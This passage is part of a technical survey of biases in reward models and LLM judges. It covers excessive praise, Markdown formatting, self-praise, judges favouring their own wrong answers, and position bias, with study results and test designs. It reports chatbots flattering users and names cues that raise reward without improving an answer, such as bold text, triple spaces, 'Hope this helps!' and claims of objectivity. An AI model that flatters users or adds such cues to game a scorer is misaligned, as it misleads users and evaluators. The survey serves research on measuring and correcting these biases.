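In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) define praise as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or work. "That is a brilliant insight" is praise by this definition, but "I understand why you feel that way" is not, because it validates a feeling without evaluating anything. They also cite evidence that praise and agreement involve distinct mechanisms inside language models, which is another reason to test for them separately.

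Praise is often deserved, so they measure only the excess. Let $V$ be the quality of the user's contribution and $E$ the quality expected from that person, both between 0 and 1. The warranted amount of praise is

$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\bigl(\beta_0 + \beta_\Delta (V - E)\bigr),$$

and if the reply contains an amount $P$, the excess is $\max(0, P - W)$. The full method does this separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, then takes a weighted sum.

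Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve a simple sum, so that $V = 1$, and let $\alpha = 1$, $\beta_0 = -1$ and $\beta_\Delta = 3$ (invented values). The warranted praise is about 0.85 for the child if $E = 0.1$, and about 0.30 for the engineer if $E = 0.95$. A reply with 0.6 units of praise is fine for the child but exceeds the warranted praise for the engineer by 0.30.

With this measure, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. The study tested chatbots, not whether reward models favour praise, but the results suggest that excessive praise is rarest on factual questions, so a test that used only those could miss it.

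An LLM judge may also be a poor standard for measuring praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared their measure with human labels using a statistic for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their measure scored 0.919, an earlier set of measures for social sycophancy scored 0.763, and GPT-5.4 as a judge scored 0.700. The comparison somewhat favours their measure, because they fitted its parameters to labels from the same two annotators, who were also authors. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses independently agreed only moderately with each other and somewhat less with the authors. Even so, 0.700 is low enough that the two-part test for bias, which relies on a judge's verdict, could easily misclassify a preference for praise.

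A praise probe therefore has to vary more than the praise itself. The tester compares the same reply with and without a sentence of praise, and adds a third version with an equally long neutral sentence to control for length. The tester would need to repeat this for good and bad contributions, for beginners and experts, and for replies that agree and disagree with the user. If praise raises the score by the same amount in every case, the reward model is responding to flattery and not to what the user has done.

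## Markdown and other formatting

Formatting, unlike padding, hedges and praise, can change an answer's score without changing its words. Most chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold and a hash sign at the start of a line makes it a header.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines format bias as a systematic difference in score between answers with the same content but different surface formatting. A tester measures it by subtracting the plain version's score from the Markdown version's. Good formatting makes some answers easier to use, so a positive gap isn't always a fault.

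### Changing the format and keeping the words

"Formatting" covers several features, and some are much easier to isolate than others:

| Format | What to count | How to remove it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | Double asterisks | Delete the asterisks | Very little |
| Paragraph breaks | Blank lines | Join the paragraphs | Very little |
| Headers | Lines that start with a hash sign | Delete the hash signs | Titles remain as stray lines |
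| Exclamation marks | "!" | Replace with full stops | The tone |
| Emojis | Emoji characters | Delete them | The meaning, if a tick or cross marks something as right or wrong |
| Links | Web addresses | Keep the link's text and delete the address | The reader loses a source |
| Lists | Lines that start with a bullet or number | Rewrite as prose | Wording and length |

Lists are the hardest formatting to test in isolation. If a tester deletes the bullets from "Grease the tin", "Add the batter" and "Bake for 40 minutes", the remaining text is choppy. Turning it into normal prose requires adding words like "first" and "then", so the score gap also includes the effect of rewriting. It is easier to start with prose that gives each step its own full sentence, then put a line break and a number before each one.

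Adding formatting can also change the content. For example, a rewriter that has to add a link may invent the URL, and the new version then deserves a lower score.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the markup without paraphrasing. They used a program to confirm that no markup remained, and read 50 pairs to check that both versions contained the same information. For bold text, a program could remove the markup instead of the model, which would guarantee identical words.

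### Seven scorers and five formats

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that open models had written to Chatbot Arena prompts, picked out those with a particular format, and removed it. They made 200 pairs for each format and showed them to seven scorers. These are the win rates of the formatted versions, in percent, with a tie counting as half a win:

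| Scorer | Type | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | Generative | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Pairwise | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 |
| FsfairX | Scalar | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | Scalar | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
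| ArmoRM | Scalar, from several sub-scores | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| Zephyr | Language model trained on preferences | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 |

Six of the seven scorers strongly favoured bold text. The first three, which read both answers together, favoured all five formats, while the other four had mixed preferences. FsfairX is biased against emojis and exclamation marks by the standard of Zhang and colleagues, under which an unbiased scorer should be near 50%, although they describe it as biased on every format except these two.

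OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger. A developer who corrects one bias should therefore retest the others.

Human preference data shows a milder version of the same pattern. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. When GPT-4 judged answers for AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The preferred answers were also longer in both datasets, so length may account for some of the difference.

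### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many biased examples it takes to make a reward model prefer a format. They removed every example with that format from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained others on the same data plus a few pairs in which a formatted answer was preferred to its unformatted version.

| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
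|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, roughly 100 pairs produced most of the effect.

I think the set-up partly explains why so few biased pairs were enough. The two answers in an added pair differ only in format, so the reward model can lower its loss on that pair only by rewarding the format. The deletions had also removed any examples in which a formatted answer lost. In an ordinary dataset, such examples would counteract the preference for formatting, so it would probably take more biased pairs to produce it.

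Deleting the formatted examples is not a good remedy either. When Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs containing bold text or lists, they lost 57% of the data, and accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better remedy was to train a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for format, and to penalise any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This brought the win rates for bold text and lists down from about 90% to 50.5% and 53.0%, with little change in accuracy.

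### Formats that suit some requests

A reward model should be expected to choose formatted answers 50% of the time only if formatting never helps the reader. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did, and they may have had good reasons.

Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B on seven formats with two sets of prompts. This time they also told the rewriters to keep the facts and all other formatting the same. On 512 prompts from a broad mix of datasets, the reward model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides for everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists.

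Numbered steps suit a how-to guide, but bullet points would be badly out of place in a reply to someone whose father has just died. An average over a broad mix of prompts can hide differences in how formatting affects the score. If lists raise the score by 1.8 points on a tenth of the prompts and lower it by 0.2 on the rest (invented numbers), the average effect is zero.

This experiment measured only the reward model's scores, so it doesn't show which preferences are biases. Explicit instructions would give a clearer standard. If the user writes "Plain text only, please, I'm pasting this into a form", an answer full of asterisks is worse than one in plain text, and a reward model that scores it higher is wrong. The tester can then reverse the instruction and ask for a bulleted list.

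### Style against correctness in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether formatting can outweigh correctness in chat, maths, code and safety. The wrong chat answers are correct ones with factual errors added. In one example, the wrong answer differs only in saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates "quantum entanglement" instead of "quantum superposition". A reward model scored the two answers 4.47 and 4.48, and it scored a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

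Each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. This gives nine comparisons per prompt, which Liu and colleagues sort into three groups:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed, plain | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
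| **Right answer: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that ignored correctness and always picked the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, while one that ignored style would score about the same on both. The Easy score minus the Hard score is therefore a useful measure of style bias, and a positive difference indicates a preference for the more elaborate style.

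| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | +42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | +24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | +35.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | +21.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | +10.5 |

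The first model had the best overall average in the original study, 70.1%, but it and 12 others in the top 20 did worse than chance on Hard. SOLAR had the highest Hard score of the 20 but scored lower on Easy than on Hard, so it seems to be biased toward plainer or shorter answers. This bias isn't visible from the Hard scores alone.

The V2 scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developer's own report, which also lists a "40M" variant that reached 93.5% on Hard. These are large improvements, but they don't prove that the newer models give fewer points for style. Normal accuracy rose too, so the score gap between right and wrong answers is probably wider, and the same style bonus could then change fewer rankings.

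The benchmark also mixes formatting with length. In the chat questions, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the Markdown wrong answers 489. Only one of the three Hard comparisons, plain against Markdown, is meant to vary formatting alone. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without altering the content, but in the safety questions the right answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172, which the loss of markup alone is unlikely to explain. The code answers shrank only from 664 to 628, so the code questions test formatting better.

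*BiasReducer* (2026) uses real answers instead of rewritten ones. Its test set is 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the shorter one and had at least as much Markdown, but the user preferred the shorter one. Like Kim and colleagues' similar test for length, it can't detect a bias toward short answers.

### What corrections change

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces CIRM, a method that corrects a trained reward model for biases related to five features at once: length, the number of blank lines, exclamation marks and double asterisks, and the share of the answer's tokens that also appear in the prompt (overlap). It does not correct for lists.

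CIRM runs 500 examples through the reward model to find neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of these features. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values, so they no longer vary with the feature. It changed 1.7% of the neurons in a small reward model called GRM and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

The paper's main claim is that CIRM reduces bias without the usual trade-offs. The RM-Bench results for FsfairX suggest a less flattering reason for the lack of trade-offs:

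| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | +38.6 |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | +39.9 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | +22.8 |
| Length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 |

CIRM barely changed FsfairX. It did slightly better on GRM, narrowing the gap from 41.0 to 38.6 points. The fixed penalty narrowed FsfairX's gap much more and also raised Normal accuracy. The method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (last row) overcorrected, leaving the model biased toward plain, short answers.

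CIRM had no visible effect on the bias toward bold text. Among five answers to each prompt, the one GRM scored highest had more bold text than the one it scored lowest in 65.3% of the pairs where the amounts differed, and in 65.0% after the correction. For FsfairX, the figure rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. The bias toward exclamation marks fell more clearly, from 67.6% to 61.9% with GRM. Policies trained on the corrected labels had higher length-adjusted win rates, by 0.4 to 4.4 points in four set-ups, though the smaller gains could be noise.

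Sun and colleagues had more success with a narrower target. They used their 500 stripped pairs to find ten internal features that respond to Markdown, and switched them off during scoring. Across six reward models, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points, Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal fell by 1.0. A successful correction should lower Easy accuracy, since some of it came from style. A wide gap between Easy and Hard remained, probably in part because the method does not correct for length. In both papers, most of the targeted signals were in the models' early layers, where one would expect superficial features such as asterisks to be detected.

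In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) produced a larger shift by changing the weight of each training example. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, so the overall score hardly changed. The researchers chose the weights using the model's losses on RM-Bench itself, so the gain may be smaller on other tests. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

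### A format nobody would have listed

All of these tests and corrections start from a list of formats that someone thought of in advance. Triple spaces between words would not have been on anyone's list. Wang and colleagues found them only because a typo in one sampled answer led their automated search to try other typographical oddities.

Skywork-V2-8B showed the odd-spacing bias on questions about politics, so it was tested on the study's other topics too, with 240 pairs for each. The bias appeared on most but not all conversational topics that called for ordinary text. The model scores 86.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, but none of the benchmark's three styles involves odd spacing, so a high score there does not rule out this bias.

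The model probably has this preference because its training data contained hardly any triple-spaced answers, which left its scores for them more or less arbitrary. Human raters are less likely to have taught the preference directly, since web pages normally display several spaces in a row as one and raters may not have been able to see the difference. For prose, a developer can avoid the problem by collapsing repeated spaces before scoring, but this would break code in languages such as Python, where indentation is part of the program.

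## Self-praise and self-preference

The automated search that found the triple-space bias also found that opening an answer to a political question with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" raised Skywork-V2-8B's score. This is self-praise, a statement in an answer that the answer itself is good, objective or thorough. Self-praise alone shouldn't earn points, because a bad answer can include it as easily as a good one.

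Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a related model wrote, whether or not the text contains praise. Self-praise also differs from praise of the user and from citing an authority. The pairs below all answer the question "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?"

| Feature | Answer without it | Answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | "Boil it for ten minutes." | "Boil it for ten minutes. This answer is accurate and complete." |
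| Praise of the user | "Boil it for ten minutes." | "Boil it for ten minutes. You clearly know your way around a kitchen." |
| Citing an authority | "Boil it for ten minutes." | "Boil it for ten minutes, as most cookery schools advise." |
| Self-preference | "Give it ten minutes in boiling water." (another model's answer) | "Boil it for ten minutes." (the judge's own answer) |

A reader can look up what cookery schools advise but has nothing to check when an answer calls itself "accurate and complete". Emphatic wording such as "ten minutes, without question" counts as confident tone rather than self-praise, because it strengthens the claim about the egg without making any claim about the answer. The self-preference pair is the hardest to build, because a tester can't change the author without changing at least some of the words.

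### Claims of objectivity, effort and helpfulness

The final test by Wang and colleagues included the objectivity sentence and several related features. The ranges below cover their three rewriters:

| Feature | Prompts | Rise in score | Judge's win rate | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening claim of objective, unbiased analysis | Opinions on politics | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 | Reward model and judge |
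| Closing with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.50 | Reward model only |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | Reward model and judge |
| Claim to have run a search, with findings | Made-up events | 0.19 to 2.68 | 0.34 to 0.56 | Neither |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Reward model and judge |

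Only the objectivity sentence is clearly self-praise. It raised the reward by about 1.27 points on average, equivalent to a 78% preference under the Bradley–Terry model, while the judge chose answers containing it about 39% of the time. The judge's bias against the sentence was mild compared with its bias against triple-spaced answers, which it chose in only 2% of pairs.

Besides praising the answer, the sentence identifies the speaker as an AI and declines to take sides, and a reward model may have learned to favour both when a user asks for a chatbot's opinion of a politician. A tester could compare the sentence with "As an AI, I don't take sides on political questions", which declines without any praise. If this version raised the score just as much, the claim of objectivity would not explain the increase.

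"Hope this helps!" expresses a wish and doesn't assert that the answer is good. Its win rate was exactly 0.50 with all three rewriters. An even mix of wins and losses would rarely produce that result, so the judge probably scored most of the pairs as ties. The phrase therefore fails the two-part test. The reward model's preference for it is still a fault, because the phrase adds about 0.9 points without improving the answer and could lift it above a slightly better one. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of the internal features of a reward model, similarly found that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement that France's capital is Paris raised its score considerably.

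Claims that the assistant learns continuously or has run a search describe the assistant or its effort, not the quality of the answer. The search claim raised the score by 2.68 points when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but by only 0.19 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5 mini when looking for candidate biases, so they may have picked out something peculiar to that model's rewrites.

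Code comments provide a cruder test of self-praise. Wu and colleagues added "# good" to wrong code and "# bad" to correct code, and these claims about quality outweighed correctness. But a penalty for "# bad" could explain the whole effect without any bonus for "# good". The confidence ratings that Leng and colleagues added to answers have the same ambiguity. A rating of 9 out of 10 amounts to a claim that the answer is probably right, but they compared high ratings with low ones, so the effect may come from a penalty for low ratings.

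This evidence only weakly supports a general self-praise bias. The one clear result involves one sentence on one topic with one reward model, and the praise is mixed with other things. This is enough to justify including self-praise in a set of tests, but not to assume that most reward models have the bias.

A better probe would use questions with known answers and add "I have checked this answer, and it is correct" to both right and wrong responses. Other copies of the same responses would get a neutral sentence of the same length. If the claim raised the scores of right and wrong responses equally, the reward model would be rewarding the claim whether or not it was true. The claim should also be in plain language, because He and colleagues identified "polished or prestigious language" as a suspected source of unearned reward in another model, RM-Mistral-7B. A phrase like "this rigorous,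 evidence-based analysis" would test self-praise and prestigious language at the same time.

### Do judges prefer their own answers because they are better?

An LLM judge can also write answers, so a tester can ask it to choose between its own answer and another model's. A preference for its own answer may be justified, because a strong model's answers are often better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tried to separate sound preferences from harmful ones. They had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, multiple-choice and programming questions, where they could check which answer was correct. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. They then looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer and calculated two rates:

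- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is the share of pairs with a wrong answer from the judge in which it still voted for that answer.

On maths, the legitimate ratio was 96.6% for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 95.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Both models scored between 81% and 89% on the other two sets of questions. Yet the Qwen model had a harmful propensity of 86% on maths and 73% on the multiple-choice questions.

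These figures are compatible because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 such pairs (invented numbers). It votes for itself in 950 of those 960 pairs and in 34 of the 40 where it was wrong. About 97% of its votes for itself are then legitimate, but it still prefers its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. The legitimate ratio is high mainly because the model rarely makes mistakes, so it is a poor measure of how the model grades them.

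Chen and colleagues also found that better models tended to be more accurate judges overall, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three sets of questions. On maths and the multiple-choice questions, better models were also more likely to vote for their own wrong answers, which Chen and colleagues describe as overconfidence. However, a judge that misunderstood a question when answering it will probably misunderstand it again when grading, and might prefer the same wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

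### A control for questions the judge got wrong

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that possibility by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer. For each question, they take the judge's answer $o_J$, which was wrong or inferior, and a better reference answer $o_R$. They then find a proxy answer $o_K$, which another model wrote and which also lost to the reference. If $s_J(A, B)$ is the probability that the judge votes for $A$ over $B$, the self-preference on that question is

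$$\Delta = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R).$$

If the judge votes for its own bad answer with probability 0.5 and for the proxy with probability 0.45, only the difference of 0.05 counts as self-preference, and the other 0.45 is ordinary judging error.

They repeated four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and just 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. The two figures are compatible because the surviving effects were usually much smaller than the original ones.

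The control also changes which judges appear biased. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Average probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over the proxy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
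| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge votes for its own inferior answers most often, but it votes for other models' inferior answers at the same 50% rate, so its choices are close to random. The largest judge makes far fewer mistakes, but it is about twice as likely to vote for an inferior answer when the answer is its own (22.3% against 10.4%). A developer who compared judges only by how often they vote for their own inferior answers would rank their self-preference in almost the reverse order.

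Some judges were less likely to vote for their own inferior outputs than for those of other models. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo compared news summaries, the difference was 18 to 23 points.

A finding that loses significance may still be true, because strong models give few wrong answers to study. On maths, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an excess of 9.4 points and narrowly missed significance, but the estimate came from only 29 questions. The largest Qwen judge still had an excess of 20.0 points, from 20 questions. For open-ended requests, language models also decided which answer was worse, so their errors affect the result.

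The result also depends on the choice of proxy. If the proxy comes from the judge's own family and the judge favours models from that family, the subtraction removes part of the bias it is meant to measure. The judge's and the proxy's bad answers can also be bad in different ways, but Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results, with more uncertainty, when they used only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

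The two studies differ on whether reasoning before voting reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own mistaken answers less often when they reasoned at length first. With the proxy control, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and increased self-preference in some judges, including Qwen models.

### Grading against a checklist

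Some developers now have judges grade an answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no requirements such as "contains no commas". This might leave less room for favouritism than asking which of two answers is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges using rubrics.

They used requirements that a program can verify, so they knew when a judge had passed an answer that should have failed. For each judge, they divided its rate of false passes on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 5% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 2.

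On simple formatting and wording instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On programming problems, where each hidden test counted as one requirement, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B (an open-weight OpenAI model) and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably made few false passes for other models, and dividing by a very small rate can produce a large ratio.

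A strong model's failures may also be subtler and harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping answers according to how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, though it fell to zero in the easiest one. The results for GPT-oss-120B were less convincing, since its ratio was 1.1 in the hardest group and 2.0 in the next, neither significantly different from 1.

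This grouping controls for how hard an answer is to grade on average, but not for the errors that a particular judge tends to miss. If GPT-5 overlooked an unusual input when writing a program, it may overlook the same input when grading that program. The proxy method of Roytburg and colleagues addresses this more directly by giving the judge another model's wrong answer to the same question.

Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with 48,562 requirements, many of them matters of opinion. No program could verify these, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the standard. After a correction for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the smallest Gemma model scored its own 10.9 points too high. Four judges from unrelated families also overrated that Gemma model's answers, by 3 to 5 points,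 so self-preference probably doesn't account for all of the 10.9. Both Llama judges were less likely to wrongly pass their own answers than other models' answers.

In the instructions test, self-preference was considerably worse when judges chose between two answers than when they used a rubric, possibly because judges can identify their own text more easily in a direct comparison. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

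### Familiar styles in scalar reward models

A scalar reward model doesn't write text, but it can favour the style of a particular language model, such as the one it started from or one whose answers were common in its training data. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their starting model's lineage slightly higher on average, and they themselves test for a broader sensitivity to style.

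They measure how closely an answer resembles a language model's writing by how predictable it is to that model. For model $m$, prompt $x$ and answer $y$,

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the next token (a word or part of a word) and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. A value closer to zero means that the text is more predictable. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently.

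Plain, common phrases are predictable to every language model, so a high value doesn't identify any one model's style. The panel-relative measure therefore subtracts the median value for the other models:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}(s_p).$$

Suppose an answer has a value of −0.40 for one model and a median of −0.55 for the others (invented numbers). The difference is +0.15, so the answer is more typical of that model than of the others. If both values are −0.20, the answer is more predictable, but the difference is zero because it is equally typical of all the models.

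The panel consisted of ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Fein and colleagues calculated the measure for 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote to 2,400 real user prompts, and correlated it with the scores of their five reward models. The mean absolute correlation was 0.08 to 0.12 for each reward model. With this many answers, chance would give a mean of about 0.01. Each reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models.

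The style measure is associated with about 1% of the variation in rank on average, and 4 to 16% for the individual models with the strongest correlations. These are rough estimates obtained by squaring the rank correlations. The older DeBERTa model was about as sensitive as the newer ones. The correlations remained significant when Fein and colleagues changed the panel or used a mean instead of the median.

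These correlations don't come from matched pairs, so some of them may reflect differences in quality. If one model writes better answers than the rest of the panel, text that resembles its writing deserves a higher score. The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, which can inflate a correlation, as it did for length. Since each prompt in the dataset has two answers, a tester could remove the effect of pooling by checking whether the answer closer to a model's style gets the higher score.

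## Position in pairwise comparisons

Position bias is a judge's response to where an answer appears in its input, unlike the biases covered so far, which are responses to features of the answer such as its length, tone, layout or author. If a judge prefers an answer when it comes first but rejects the same answer when it comes second, either the order or chance changed the result.

Only pairwise preference models and LLM judges that compare two answers can have this bias, because a scalar reward model scores each answer alone.

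### The swap test

To test for position bias, a tester has the scorer judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. There are three possible results:

- The verdicts are consistent if the scorer picks the same answer both times, or calls a tie both times.
- They favour first place if it picks whichever answer comes first.
- They favour second place if it picks whichever answer comes second.

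*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also counts a tie in one order and a win for the answer shown first in the other as favouring first place.

An inconsistent pair doesn't prove that order matters. LLM judges usually generate text with some randomness, so a verdict can change even when the input doesn't. The tester therefore also needs to rerun some pairs in the same order. Here are invented results for three judges on 100 pairs each:

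| | Consistent after a swap | First place both times | Second place both times | Same verdict on a rerun in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy judge | 82 | 9 | 9 | 82 |
| First-place judge | 82 | 16 | 2 | 96 |
| Mixed judge | 82 | 9 | 9 | 96 |

The noisy judge prefers one response in every pair but has a 10% chance of voting for the other on each run. Its two votes on a pair conflict when exactly one of them departs from that preference, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Either vote is equally likely to be the one that departs, so the conflicting pairs split evenly between two votes for first place and two votes for second. Rerunning the pairs in the same order produces conflicts at the same rate.

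The first-place judge has 16 contradictions in one direction and 2 in the other. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.1% of the time. The mixed judge's contradictions split evenly, like the noisy judge's, so a tester who skipped the reruns would mistake them for noise. But the mixed judge rarely changes its verdict on a rerun, so order must cause most of its contradictions. It presumably favours first place on some pairs and second place on others.

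Shi and colleagues summarise the direction of the bias with a score called preference fairness, which runs from −1 (always first place) to +1 (always second place). If $p$ pairs favour first place and $r$ favour second place, the score before scaling is

$$r\cdot\frac{r}{r+p} - p\cdot\frac{p}{r+p} = r - p.$$

The formula is a difference between two counts. The first-place judge scores −0.14, and the other two score 0. A score of 0 means that the two directions balance, but order may still strongly affect individual pairs.

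### Rates for LLM judges

In the largest recent test, Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in both orders. They combined the two verdicts on each pair, counting any inconsistency as a tie. For 500 of the pairs, they repeated the whole procedure twice more:

| Judge | Consistent after a swap | Same combined verdict all three times |
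|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never changed its combined verdict on a repeat, yet it was inconsistent on 14.2% of pairs when the order was swapped, so the inconsistency must come from order, not randomness. GPT-6 Luna changed its combined verdict at least once on 19.3% of the repeated pairs, so noise may account for much of its inconsistency. Han and Kim don't report whether the inconsistent verdicts favoured first or second place, but they released every verdict, so other researchers could check.

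These rates may understate the inconsistency, because the sample excluded pairs that the human voter had called a tie. Other recent tests found more inconsistency. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, eight judges were inconsistent on 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the best judge on 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three smaller models on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistency rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A judge that picked at random would be inconsistent on half of the pairs, or two-thirds if it could also declare ties. Llama 3 8B exceeded both rates, so its verdicts must have depended heavily on position.

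*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges on 439 pairs of answers, both swapping the order of the answers and rerunning the comparison unchanged. ChatGPT gave the same verdict on 90.6% of reruns but on only 56.6% of swaps. For GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 85.6% and 81.8%, so most of its changed verdicts after swaps could have been noise. With three or four answers to choose from, most judges were consistent less than half the time. Chance explains some of that drop, since a judge choosing at random would be consistent 50% of the time with two answers but only 25% with four.

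Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on two benchmarks, MT-Bench (chat) and DevBench (software development). The percentages below for first and second place are calculated from their published consistency and fairness scores, so they are approximate:

| Judge | MT-Bench: consistent | First place | Second place | DevBench: consistent | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 8% | 10% | 83% | 15% | 2% |
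| GPT-4o | 76% | 18% | 6% | 80% | 16% | 4% |
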